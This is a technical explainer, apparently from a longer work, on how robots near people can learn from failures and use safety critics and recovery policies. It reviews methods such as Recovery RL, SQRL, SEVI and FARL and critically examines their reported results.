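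Near misses can also be mistaken for successes. The die-casting operator's colleagues had previously seen him inside the robot's area while the robot was running, and had warned him. He came out unhurt each time, and CDC suggests that he had become overconfident. Reward-based training can go wrong in the same way. If a robot is rewarded only for completing a handover, it scores the same whether it moves the mug safely or skims it past the person's face.

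### Learning from a push

A person can also correct the robot before anything goes wrong. Many robot arms yield to a push, but under ordinary *impedance control* they spring back to their planned path afterwards. If that path tilts a cup the arm is carrying, the cup will still spill. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a method in which the robot treats the push as evidence that its plan was wrong.

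The robot scores each possible path ξ by adding up features, such as how much the cup tilts or how close the arm comes to a person:

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each Φ is the total for one feature along the path, and each θ is the weight the robot gives it. When someone pushes, the software bends the planned path ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted, ξ_H. It then updates each weight:

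θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose the robot starts by ignoring tilt, so tilt has a weight of 0. If the planned path has a total tilt of 10, the corrected path has 4, and α is 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (4 − 10) = −0.6. Tilting now lowers the score, so during the same task the robot plans a new path that keeps the cup more upright.

The researchers tested the method with ten people and three household tasks: keeping a cup upright, moving closer to a table and going around a laptop instead of over it. They gave the robot a wrong objective each time and compared the method with impedance control alone. With learning, the robot did the tasks better, and people spent less time and effort correcting it. The test was small, and a person could see and push against every error in it.

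A push is more informative than a spill because it shows the robot both that something was wrong and which way to move. A spoken "stop" shows when something was wrong but not which way to move. The robot can still draw the wrong conclusion from a push. Someone who lifts the arm away from a laptop also moves it further from the table, so the robot may learn to avoid tables. The researchers therefore tried updating only one weight at a time in later work. They acknowledge that the method does not yet handle preferences about timing, which matter a lot when an arm is bringing someone hot tea.

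The larger problem for safety is that a missing correction is weak evidence that a movement was safe. A frail person may not have the strength to push the arm away, or may not see the mug coming. Pushing an arm that holds hot tea is also hazardous. *Robot Behavior Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interactions Based on Learned Safety Preferences* (Majd and Soltani-Zarrin, 2025) applies learned preferences to safety, but a preference is not a safe limit. Someone who has grown used to the robot may want it to move faster, even though hot tea would scald them just as badly as before.

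### Marking the moment of failure

Someone or something has to label an outcome as a failure before a robot can learn from it. A simulator can do this automatically. On a real robot, a sensor may detect that a mug has left the gripper, but a person has to report that someone was scalded. People also disagree about what they see, as the two observers in the tablet experiment did.

Deciding how far back to assign blame is harder. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early error can go unnoticed until a later contact triggers the failure. For example, the arm may take the mug by its rim and spill the tea ten seconds later, when the person pulls on the handle. If the failure label covers only the last half second, the robot will learn to associate the spill with the release instead of the bad grasp, but a label covering the whole attempt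 will also include harmless movements.

Reinforcement learning counts a penalty against the actions that led to it, but the discount on later rewards, γ, reduces the penalty's weight with every step back in time. If γ is 0.99 and the robot acts five times a second, an action taken ten seconds before the penalty receives about 61 per cent of its weight, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. At 50 actions a second, it receives less than 1 per cent. An engineer who speeds up the control cycle without adjusting γ may therefore remove most of the penalty for the bad grasp.

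Accident records have the same difficulty over a longer period. Litton argued that Ford had neither sent Williams for training nor kept him out of the store while the lockout system was off. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that Litton could not recover its settlement from Ford. The court based its decision on the law about who must reimburse whom and did not settle whether Ford had been careless. Anyone who used the verdict as a label would record the manufacturer as at fault and might leave out training and lockout.

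The label "worker error" is no more reliable. In the die-casting case, NIOSH wrote that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor, yet it also recommended fences instead of rails and warned about posts that create pinch points. Some records contain only one side's account. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reports a claim by the husband of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, that a malfunctioning robot crushed her head in 2015. His claim, made in a lawsuit, is a reason to investigate but does not establish the cause.

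### Using failures without copying them

Even a correctly labelled failure can make a robot worse if the training method imitates it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, using a wheeled robot that had to cross cluttered rooms without hitting anything. They ran an existing policy in a simulated room and sorted the recordings by outcome. Of 200,000 recorded steps, about 20,000 (a little over an hour of simulated driving at five steps a second) came from attempts that ended in a collision.

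They used *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without further trials. One network estimates Q, the total future reward to expect after a given action. Another estimates V, the value of the situation the robot is in. The difference, A = Q − V, is positive when an action is better than the situation would lead one to expect. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, each with the weight

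exp(βA)

where β sets how strongly the advantage counts. With β at 1, as in the study, an action with A = 0 has a weight of 1 and an action with A = −1 has a weight of about 0.37. The weight never reaches zero. If collisions are in the data for the policy, training therefore still copies the actions that led to them, only less strongly. This is probably part of the reason why simple mixing does badly. Wang and colleagues put the problem more generally: a collision shows what to avoid but provides no good action to imitate.

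To fix this, they train Q and V on both kinds of recording but let the policy copy only the successful ones. The collisions lower the estimated value of risky situations, so the policy copies a cautious success more strongly than one in which the robot nearly hit something. In the mug example, spills would lower the estimated value of fast swings, so the policy would copy the slower successful handovers more strongly.

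Wang and colleagues compared four methods in three simulated rooms, with 50 tasks per room and three trials per task. The remaining attempts ran out of time.

| Training method | Success, all rooms (%) | Collisions, all rooms (%) | Collisions, hardest room (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of successes | 82.2 | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, successes only | 83.3 | 12.3 | 27.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, successes and collisions mixed | 80.8 | 14.8 | 32.4 |
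| Reinforcement learning, separate roles | 85.3 | 10.9 | 25.3 |

The ranking supports the argument, but the differences are small. The new method outperformed the same algorithm trained only on successes by 1.4 percentage points, and this comparison is the fairest measure of what the collisions added. The reported spreads are 1.6 points for the new method and 2.7 for the other, so chance could account for much of the gain.

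The comparison with simple mixing has another weakness. Wang and colleagues limited collisions to 1.5 per cent of the examples used to train Q and V, although collisions made up 10 per cent of the data. If the mixed version drew its examples evenly, it was trained on nearly seven times as many collisions. Some of its poor result may then come from the higher proportion of collisions rather than the mixing of roles.

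The policies also ran on a real wheeled robot and a real four-legged one. Only the new method completed the test courses without hitting something or getting stuck, and it also avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. These were individual runs, so they don't give a reliable collision rate. The training collisions were with simulated obstacles, and each carried the same penalty, however hard the impact.

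The method also limits what a robot can learn from its failures, because the policy copies only actions from successful attempts. The robot can learn to favor the safer movements in its recordings, but it cannot learn how to rescue a tipping mug unless a successful attempt includes such a rescue.

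## Estimating the risk of an action from past failures

Recorded failures can also help a robot after training. The safety critic introduced earlier uses them to estimate the risk of each movement just before the robot makes it. The critic is a second network that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the estimated probability of an unsafe event.

### A limit on the chance of failure

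Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of the possible states s, the possible actions a, a reward, and the probability of each next state s′ given the present state and action. It assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, add a label c, which is 1 if a state breaks a safety limit and 0 if it doesn't. They then look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

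Q(s₀, a₀) ≤ ε

Here, Q measures risk rather than reward, as the chance of a future failure estimated from the first state and action of an attempt. The highest risk the designer will accept is ε.

The limit on cost described earlier applies to an average, so ten spills in one bad attempt weigh as much as one spill in each of ten attempts. The limit on Q applies to the chance that an attempt contains any failure. Any ε above 0 accepts some failures. With ε at 0.01, the robot could spill tea in one handover out of a hundred and still meet the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that robots that interact with people should never injure them while exploring. A designer can express this by setting ε to 0, but no critic trained on a finite number of recordings can show that a risk is exactly zero.

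Thananjeyan and colleagues use a yes-or-no label because it is easier to provide than a graded one. The person labeling only has to decide whether tea left the mug. But a few drops on the saucer and a large spill of hot tea in someone's lap are both labeled 1.

### How the critic calculates risk

The critic's estimate follows from one equation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the current state is a failure, c is 1 and the second term is 0, so the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is γ times the average risk one step later.

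The factor (1 − c) ends the sum at the first failure. Without it, tea that ran into someone's lap for ten steps would count as ten failures, and Q could rise above 1, which a probability can't do. When the factor is included and γ is 1, Q is the probability that the attempt will include a failure. But the critic's estimate leaves out everything after the first failure, so it can't distinguish a robot that rights the mug at once from one that keeps pouring.

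Suppose γ is 0.9 and the mug is certain to hit the armrest and spill. The risk is 1 at the spill, 0.9 one step earlier, then 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. If the alarm threshold is 0.65, the critic's estimate first crosses it four steps before the spill. At ten decisions a second, that leaves 0.4 seconds, in which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers 10 centimetres.

Some policies run planned actions for half a second without using new images, which is longer than this warning. The critic therefore has to check each action against fresh sensor readings, because a single check at the start could miss the danger.

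The discount also makes the estimate depend on both how likely a failure is and how soon it will come, so a value of 0.66 can mean certain failure in four steps or a 73 per cent chance of failure in one. If a spill has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the estimate never exceeds 0.5 until the outcome is settled, so a threshold of 0.65 gives no warning. Someone about to receive hot tea would presumably want a much lower threshold.

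The true value of Q is unknown, so a network learns to estimate it from recorded steps. Each record contains a state, an action, the label and the next state. The training program calculates the right-hand side of the equation using the network's own estimate for the next state, then adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to it. At first, only the moments just before a failure get a high risk, but repeated training raises the estimates for earlier moments too. The program takes the estimate for the next state from a copy of the network that changes more slowly, because otherwise each adjustment would also shift the value the network is being trained to match.

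### Learners that forget disasters

An early reason for training a separate network to predict danger was that ordinary reinforcement learners can lose what they have learned about it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and trains on a store of past experience. As the network gets better at avoiding a disaster, examples of it become rare in the store or drop out. Training then hardly corrects the estimates for dangerous states, and the policy can drift back into them. A large penalty doesn't help, because it is stored in those examples and disappears with them. A self-driving car trained this way would occasionally have to hit pedestrians to keep learning to avoid them.

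They demonstrate the problem with a game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began to move uphill every time and fell. A robot rewarded for quick handovers faces much the same problem, because more speed earns more reward until the tea spills.

The *intrinsic fear* method adds a second network to the one that learns the value of each action. This second network estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next k steps. It trains on two separate memories, one of safe states and one of the k states before each catastrophe, and draws half of every batch from each. The danger memory keeps its examples even when new ones become rare. When training the first network, the program subtracts λF from its target, where F is the second network's estimate for the next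 state and λ sets how much that estimate counts.

With this addition, every learner stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, setting k to 5 gave mixed results. On the bad runs, fear rose only in the last five steps, when the pole could no longer be saved, so the researchers raised k to 20 to make the warning come early enough to act on.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learner with fear scored more points but lost lives about as often as the one without. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it found a strategy in which losing lives raised its score. This can happen with any penalty, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

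F is not a true probability either, because danger states make up half of its training examples. If only one state in a hundred is dangerous in practice, an F of 0.5 corresponds to about a 1 per cent chance of danger. This matters little for a penalty, since the designer can adjust λ, but it would mislead anyone who set a threshold on F as though it were a probability.

### SQRL, a critic that screens actions

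*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses the estimate of danger to restrict what the robot may do. In its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the robot first practises where failures do little damage, such as in a simulator, and trains a critic with the equation above. It then learns a harder task. The policy generates several possible actions, the software discards those whose risk the critic estimates to be above ε, and the robot takes one of the rest. If all of them are too risky, it takes the least risky.

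The risk of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards. Tilting a mug slightly is harmless if the policy then levels it, but dangerous if the policy is still making random movements. A critic trained on everything the robot did early in training would therefore rate even careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on attempts in which it was already screening actions, so its estimates hold only while the screening stays on.

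SQRL was tested in simulation. A four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, and about three times as often without a critic. A five-fingered hand that had to turn a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, although a learner without the critic learned to turn it better. In a third task, the learner could take a short path between two pits of lava or a longer one around them. It went around them when the threshold ε was 0.05 and between them when ε was 0.2, so a designer can use the threshold to choose how much risk to accept.

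Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the risk stays below ε, but the proof needs four assumptions that they do not make in the experiments:

- The critic's estimates are correct.
- Its training data cover every state and action the robot meets later.
- A safe action always exists.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.

The last assumption rules out the rare accidents that worry people most. The assumption about data fails when someone reaches for the mug in a way that none of the recordings show.

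### Penalising risk or blocking an action

Intrinsic fear penalizes dangerous states during training, so the policy learns to avoid them. The robot doesn't have to run anything extra afterwards, but this also means the policy's actions go unchecked. A policy that has learned not to swing a half-full mug may still swing a full mug if it never practised with one.

Blocking checks each action just before the robot carries it out. It can stop a dangerous action in a new situation, provided the critic rates that action as dangerous. But blocking alone does not change the policy, which may keep proposing the same movement, so the arm may repeatedly stop and start in front of the person. The robot also needs an alternative to the blocked action. SQRL looks for another action from the same policy, while other systems hand control to a recovery policy.

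The two approaches can be combined, as in SQRL, which also penalises predicted risk when it updates the policy, so the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the critic would block. For a robot near a person, blocking seems more important than the penalty, because the designer cannot foresee every situation during training. How well blocking works depends on how accurately the critic predicts risk.

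### When the critic has no relevant data

A neural network returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. A critic trained on handovers to adults might return 0.05 for a child who grabs the mug by the rim, and that number would look the same as a 0.05 based on a thousand similar handovers. A difference between the situations a model was trained on and those where it is used is called *distribution shift*.

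Contact makes risk harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the physics changes abruptly when an object goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. Recordings of a mug one centimetre from someone's fingers may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens when it touches them.

The critic has no measure of its *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant data. More recordings would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance, such as whether the person sneezes.

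An *ensemble* measures the uncertainty of a risk estimate by training several critics from different random starting points. The critics tend to agree only where data are plentiful. If five critics return 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, their estimates vary so widely that the moderate average of 0.27 is hardly worth trusting. *Dropout* gets a similar spread from one network by repeating the calculation, perhaps ten times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time.

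*Evidential learning* needs only one calculation. The network returns four numbers: m, the best estimate of the risk on a log-odds scale; ν, the strength of the evidence for m; and α and β, which describe how much the outcomes vary. The epistemic uncertainty is then

β / (ν(α − 1))

For example, when α is 3 and β is 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 if ν is 1 and 0.05 if ν is 10. Training penalizes the network when it returns strong evidence for an estimate that is far off.

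None of these methods reliably detects unfamiliar situations. The training penalty in evidential learning applies only to recorded examples, so nothing directly forces the network to return a low ν in situations absent from the recordings. Its uncertainty there is also an extrapolation. Five critics trained on the same recordings can all produce the same wrong estimate.

The critic can also be trained to estimate risk conservatively. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* describes this approach and includes a proof that the likelihood of catastrophic failure is bounded in every round of training. The paper also analyses the resulting trade-off between safety and policy improvement.

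### SEVI on a real robot arm

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested whether an uncertainty estimate prevents failures on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a computer motherboard. It had two cameras, measured the force at its gripper, and made ten decisions a second for up to 12 seconds per attempt. Excessive contact force and entry into a forbidden zone on the motherboard counted as unsafe. People watched the training recordings and marked the first moment of any failure, and every later moment in that recording also counted as unsafe.

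Before each action, an evidential critic estimates the risk and the epistemic uncertainty. If the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, a recovery policy takes over. Shithil and Liu set these limits beforehand, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. They discount future failures by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a certain failure would reach the risk limit 42 steps before it happened, which is 4.2 seconds or about a third of an attempt.

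Each method had three training sessions of three hours on the real arm. The researchers counted unsafe events throughout each session, then measured success over 50 attempts with the final policy. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard learner, no protection | 56 | 0.71 |
| SAC, another standard learner, no protection | 49 | 0.61 |
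| SAC with a penalty for unsafe events | 37 | 0.70 |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery policy | 35 | 0.68 |
| SEVI, risk limit only | 32 | 0.66 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty limits | 15 | 0.83 |

The fairest comparison is between SEVI and the SQRL-style critic, since both used the same recovery policy. With SEVI, unsafe events fell from 35 to 15 and the success rate rose from 0.68 to 0.83. The spread between sessions was only three or four events, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, even with three sessions each. The uncertainty limit seems to account for most of the gain, because SEVI without it did about as well as the older critic.

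The robot that was interrupted more readily also learned the task better, possibly because fewer of its attempts ended in failure, which gave the policy more useful practice.

The penalty and the SQRL-style critic had similar totals, at 37 and 35 events, but they were added to different learners. The penalty cut SAC's events by about a quarter, whereas the critic and recovery policy together cut SERL's by more than a third. This is some evidence that blocking works better than penalising, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

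SEVI's advantage was smaller in simulation. Unsafe events fell from 220 to 154 when the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack, and from 358 to 310 when it had to place a nut on a peg. The real arm still had an unsafe event every 12 minutes on average, which may be tolerable when a robot is practising with a USB plug but hardly when it is practising with hot tea beside a person.

Shithil and Liu also report that raising or lowering both limits by 20 per cent changed the success rate on the USB task by less than 5 per cent. They don't report how these changes affected the number of unsafe events, which matters more for safety.

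Accuracy is a better argument for evidential learning than speed. On the USB task, the evidential critic predicted failures better than the ensemble of five in both familiar and changed surroundings. It was also faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds per evaluation on the real robot's task, compared with 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for the ensemble. But the robot makes ten decisions a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each, so even the ensemble was fast enough.

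To check that the uncertainty reflects missing data, they trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck in a narrow space between two ports. The uncertainty fell as the number of recordings rose, as it should. But all of these critics had seen examples of this place, so the test is weaker evidence of how the uncertainty behaves around entirely new dangers.

### The same critic in unfamiliar surroundings

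Shithil and Liu then added unfamiliar objects around the slot and rearranged the cables. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of unsafe attempts the critic flags and the share of safe attempts it does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy, familiar | Balanced accuracy, changed | Unsafe attempts caught, changed (%) | Safe attempts left alone, changed (%) |
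|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL-style | 0.70 | 0.58 | 51 | 65 |
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.58 | 40 | 77 |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.64 | 43 | 85 |
| SEVI | 0.84 | 0.74 | 57 | 91 |

SEVI's 0.74 is clearly better than the SQRL-style critic's 0.58, but most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. SEVI still missed 43 per cent of the unsafe attempts. Some new objects and a few moved cables were enough to cause these misses, although the task was the same. A different person in the chair would probably change the scene more.

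The full critic also raised far fewer false alarms than the version with only a risk limit, which raised no alarm in 64 per cent of safe attempts. Adding an uncertainty limit can only increase the number of alarms, so the two versions must also have differed in something else, perhaps their risk thresholds. The uncertainty limit may therefore account for less of the improvement in predictions than the comparison suggests.

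False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the tea robot makes 1,000 handovers, ten of them unsafe, and its critic performs as SEVI did in changed surroundings. The critic would catch about six of the ten unsafe handovers and raise about 89 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and each would set off a recovery movement with a full mug near a person.

This test measured only the critic's predictions. The researchers counted the 15 and 35 unsafe events in the familiar set-up, so the study does not show how well SEVI prevents failures when the surroundings change.

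### A fixed look-ahead for a walking robot

With the discount in the risk equation, the estimated risk decreases gradually with distance from the failure. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) instead use a fixed window in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Their critic estimates whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H time steps without an event that ends the attempt. They don't specify these events, but most are presumably falls, since the paper is about loss of balance.

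The program can get the labels directly from recordings. If an attempt fails at step 100 and H is 25, the program labels the states in the last 25 steps unsafe and the earlier ones safe. States closer to the failure get more weight in training because their link to it is more certain. As in intrinsic fear, a separate memory keeps the unsafe examples available after failures become rare.

Ju and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 25 and 50 for H. With H at 1, the critic was short-sighted, and the robot failed more often under strong disturbances. With H at 50, the robot was harder to train and often too cautious. An H of 25, or half a second, worked best overall, although the paper's list of settings gives 5. The best value may well differ for a seated person and a mug, since it depends on how quickly the arm can stop and how far ahead anyone can predict a hand's movement.

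Ju and colleagues compared the critic with an earlier fall predictor, SafeFall, while shoving the simulated robot. On flat ground, the new critic gave warning an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a failure, against 12 steps for SafeFall. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. They report that the critic mistook 8 per cent of unsafe episodes on flat ground for safe ones, against 17 per cent for SafeFall. But they put its overall accuracy at only 62 per cent, which doesn't fit with error rates below 10 per cent for both safe and unsafe episodes, so the warning times are probably the more useful result.

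When the critic predicts trouble, a filter changes the action by the smallest amount that should restore safety. Training also rewards the policy for proposing actions close to the corrected ones, so that the filter needs to intervene less often. In simulation, the robot fell less often with this system than with an ordinary policy or a safety filter that looked only one step ahead.

Uncertainty has opposite effects in the two systems. In SEVI, high uncertainty is enough to stop an action. Ju and colleagues use an ensemble of five critics and rely on the more pessimistic ones, which makes the estimate more cautious when the critics disagree. But their filter permits a larger breach of its safety condition when disagreement is high. This may make sense for a walking robot, because a strong correction based on a poor estimate could knock it over. Near a person, SEVI's rule seems the better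 default, as long as the recovery movement is safer than the action it replaces.

### What these critics learned to predict

A critic estimates the chance of whatever event its developers labelled. None of these studies labelled an injury.

| Study | Events that counted as failure | Setting | Person in the robot's task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | Falling off the hill, dropping the pole, losing a life in a game | Simulated tasks and games | No |
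| Srinivasan and colleagues | Falling into lava, a robot's fall, a dropped cube | Simulation | No |
| Shithil and Liu, blocks and nut | Dropped or displaced blocks; a dropped, jammed or out-of-reach nut | Simulation | No |
| Shithil and Liu, USB | Excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone | Real arm | No, but people steered the arm for demonstrations and marked failures |
| Ju and colleagues | An event that ends the attempt, presumably a fall | Simulation | No |

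The USB task is the most similar to the tea robot's task, because excessive force on a motherboard and on a hand may have similar causes, such as a wrong position estimate or a push that goes on too long. But a person may flinch, reach out or change their mind during a handover, so the critic would need recordings in which a person, or at least a dummy in the chair, moves. Like the staged spills and dropped mugs described earlier, these recordings could teach it when a spill is likely, but not how badly the tea would scald someone.

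Developers could partly make up for this by training a separate critic for each type of event, each with its own threshold. They might accept a risk of 0.3 for dripping tea on the saucer, but limit the risk of spilling it over someone's lap to 0.001 or less.

The critics described here are not designed for limits that low. During training, SEVI treats every risk below 1 per cent as 1 per cent to keep the calculation stable, so it cannot learn to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. A robot that serves tea three times a day would scald someone about eleven times a year at the higher risk and about once every nine years at the lower.

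## Moving out of danger once risk is detected

A risk estimate can prevent injury only if the robot acts on it. When the critic predicts that the mug is about to tip, the robot has to replace its planned movement with another, and a badly chosen replacement can also hurt the person.

### Reaching safety, repairing the task and resuming it

*Recovery* can mean three things in robotics: reaching a safe state, repairing the task, or resuming it. Suppose a robot is handing someone a mug of tea when the mug slips in the gripper and tilts over the person's lap. The robot can reach a safe state by moving the mug clear of the person and bringing it upright. It can repair the task by setting the mug down and taking a better grip, or resume the handover from where it stopped. A robot can do one of these without the others. For example, if it puts the mug back on the table and leaves it there, the person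 is safe but the handover is unfinished. Tightening the grip while the mug is still above the person's lap repairs the task but leaves the person in danger.

The names of methods are also confusing. Li, Lei and colleagues point out in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) that many "recovery" methods try to prevent a failure, whereas recovery ordinarily starts after one.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate mechanisms for prevention and repair, and leaves the trained policy unchanged. Before the arm moves, a safety filter predicts where the gripper and the object in it will go. It allows the planned actions only up to the point where either would come too close to an obstacle. If even the first action is too risky, the arm retreats a short way, upwards and away from the nearest obstacle, then checks again with new images. After a failure such as a dropped object, a repair routine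 finds the object, picks it up and checks the width of the gripper to confirm that it is holding something. The routine then carries the object close to its destination, where the policy resumes.

The policy on its own broke contact limits in 52.6 per cent of 900 test runs, even though its developers had trained it on safe demonstrations. CarryOn reduced this to 6.1 per cent. Recovery success rose from 13 to 80 per cent once the system reused repair routines it had revised after earlier failures. Recovery success measures task completion, so this increase is not evidence that anyone would be safer.

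A repair can also create a hazard. When CarryOn fails to retrieve an object, it moves the gripper back and opens it. This is harmless with the carrot in the researchers' example, but if a faulty reading showed the gripper as empty when it held a mug of hot tea, the robot would drop the mug.

### What the tea-carrying arm can do

| Response | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The mug is upright and clear of the person | A sharp stop spills the tea, or the mug stays above the lap |
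| Slow down | The danger is uncertain and still some distance away | The arm makes the same mistake a little later |
| Retreat | The way back is clear and only the robot holds the mug | The arm pulls the mug out of the person's hand |
| Yield to a push | The person can see the danger and push against it | The push tips the mug, or the person is too weak to push |
| Ask for help | The robot can wait safely | Nobody comes in time |

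Even stopping takes some care. While a mug slows down, the surface of the tea tilts and climbs the front wall by roughly

h = r × a / g

where r is the radius of the mug, a is the deceleration and g is gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Take a mug with a radius of 4 centimetres, moving at 0.5 metres per second. If the arm slows at 2 metres per second squared, it stops within about 6 centimetres, but the tea climbs 8 millimetres. At 0.5 metres per second squared, the tea climbs only 2 millimetres, but the arm needs 25 centimetres to stop. A sudden stop also starts a wave, which can rise higher than the formula gives. An early warning therefore helps twice over, because it leaves room to stop and allows the arm to stop gently.

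The robot has to keep the person safe until somebody arrives, so asking for help isn't really an alternative to reaching a safe state, though it can be the right choice afterwards. Gao and colleagues warn that a robot that needs less human help may be cheaper to run, but withholding help it needs can make it less safe.

### Recovery RL

The recovery policy in SEVI follows an idea from Recovery RL, a method that Thananjeyan and colleagues developed in 2020. Recovery RL uses a task policy that learns only to complete the task and a recovery policy that learns only to lower the risk.

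The researchers began by deliberately collecting examples of failure. For tasks with obstacles, they started the robot in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, a gripper had to pull out a red block without toppling any blocks. The researchers guided the gripper to the block and then added random noise to its commands. Of the 20,000 steps they recorded for this task, only 363 included a violation.

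They then trained a safety critic and the recovery policy on these recordings. In one version, the recovery policy is a network that directly outputs the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the other, the robot learns a model of how its actions change the scene and uses it to plan several steps that keep the risk low.

Once the robot starts practising the task, the task policy proposes an action at every step, and the critic estimates its risk. If the risk is at or below the threshold ε, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes an action from the recovery policy. All three networks continue to learn from the results.

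When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL labels the task policy's record with the action it proposed, not the one the robot took, and pairs it with what actually happened next. Suppose the task policy proposes swinging the mug forward and the recovery policy draws the arm back. The task policy learns that proposing a forward swing gets the mug no closer to the person. If the record contained only the backward movement, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot took, because they have to learn what movements do.

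As a result, the task policy learns that fast swings are useless, but not that they spill tea. If someone later switched off the recovery policy to speed up the robot, the task policy would have little experience of the effects of the riskier movements it proposes.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by dividing successes by violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation. It scored three times higher on a real surgical research arm, which had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. The results are good evidence for separating the two policies, but the ratio is a poor measure of safety because it can rise even when violations increase. A robot with 10 successes and one spill scores 5.5, while one with 100 successes and ten spills scores about 9.2.

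In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery came too late or didn't work. When a second arm moved back and forth through the scene, the share fell to between 27 and 55 per cent. On the real arm it was zero, so the critic missed every violation. With the settings used there, a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, even a certain failure would trigger the switch to recovery at most five steps ahead. A better recovery policy could have reduced violations in the block task, but not on the real arm.

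### Failure-Aware RL

Li and colleagues apply the same division of work to a robot that has already learned a task from demonstrations and is improving with practice. They want to reduce failures that a person has to put right, such as spilled water or broken glass. Their method, FARL, uses three kinds of demonstration:

- Task demonstrations show the robot completing the task.
- Recovery demonstrations show it avoiding or escaping from a near-failure.
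- Failure demonstrations show it failing.

On the real arm, an operator needed 10 to 20 minutes to record each kind, or up to an hour per task.

The task and failure demonstrations train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the scene will look like after an action and whether it will count as a failure. Before the robot acts, the program runs the task policy inside this model for a few steps and adds up the predicted failures:

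C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

Here cᵢ is the predicted failure at step i, H is the number of steps the program looks ahead, and γ reduces the weight of later steps. The robot follows the task policy if C is at or below a threshold, and the recovery policy otherwise. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the model predicts failures of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, C is about 0.37, which would trigger recovery if the threshold were 0.3.

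Unlike Recovery RL, FARL trains the task policy on the recovery action the robot took during an intervention, rather than the action the task policy had proposed. The task policy can therefore learn to make the safer movement itself.

Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks in which a robot can knock a puck or ball out of bounds, push a fragile object into a wall or hit a vase. FARL had failures in 43.6 per cent fewer attempts than Uni-O4, the same kind of learner without protection. When the researchers replaced FARL's world model with a critic like the one in Recovery RL, failures rose in all four tasks, and by 92 per cent in the one with a rolling ball. This suggests that looking ahead step by step helps most when objects keep moving on their own, as tea does.

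On a real Franka arm, FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1 per cent compared with Uni-O4. The arm had 50 practice attempts at each of three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and knocking a ball across uneven turf. The chart behind this result shows failed steps rather than separate accidents, so one long failure may count more than several short ones.

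The paper also reports that performance rose by 11.3 per cent on average. The average scores show that this gain is measured against FARL's own starting point.

| Real-arm task | Uni-O4, before | Uni-O4, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Moving flower | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
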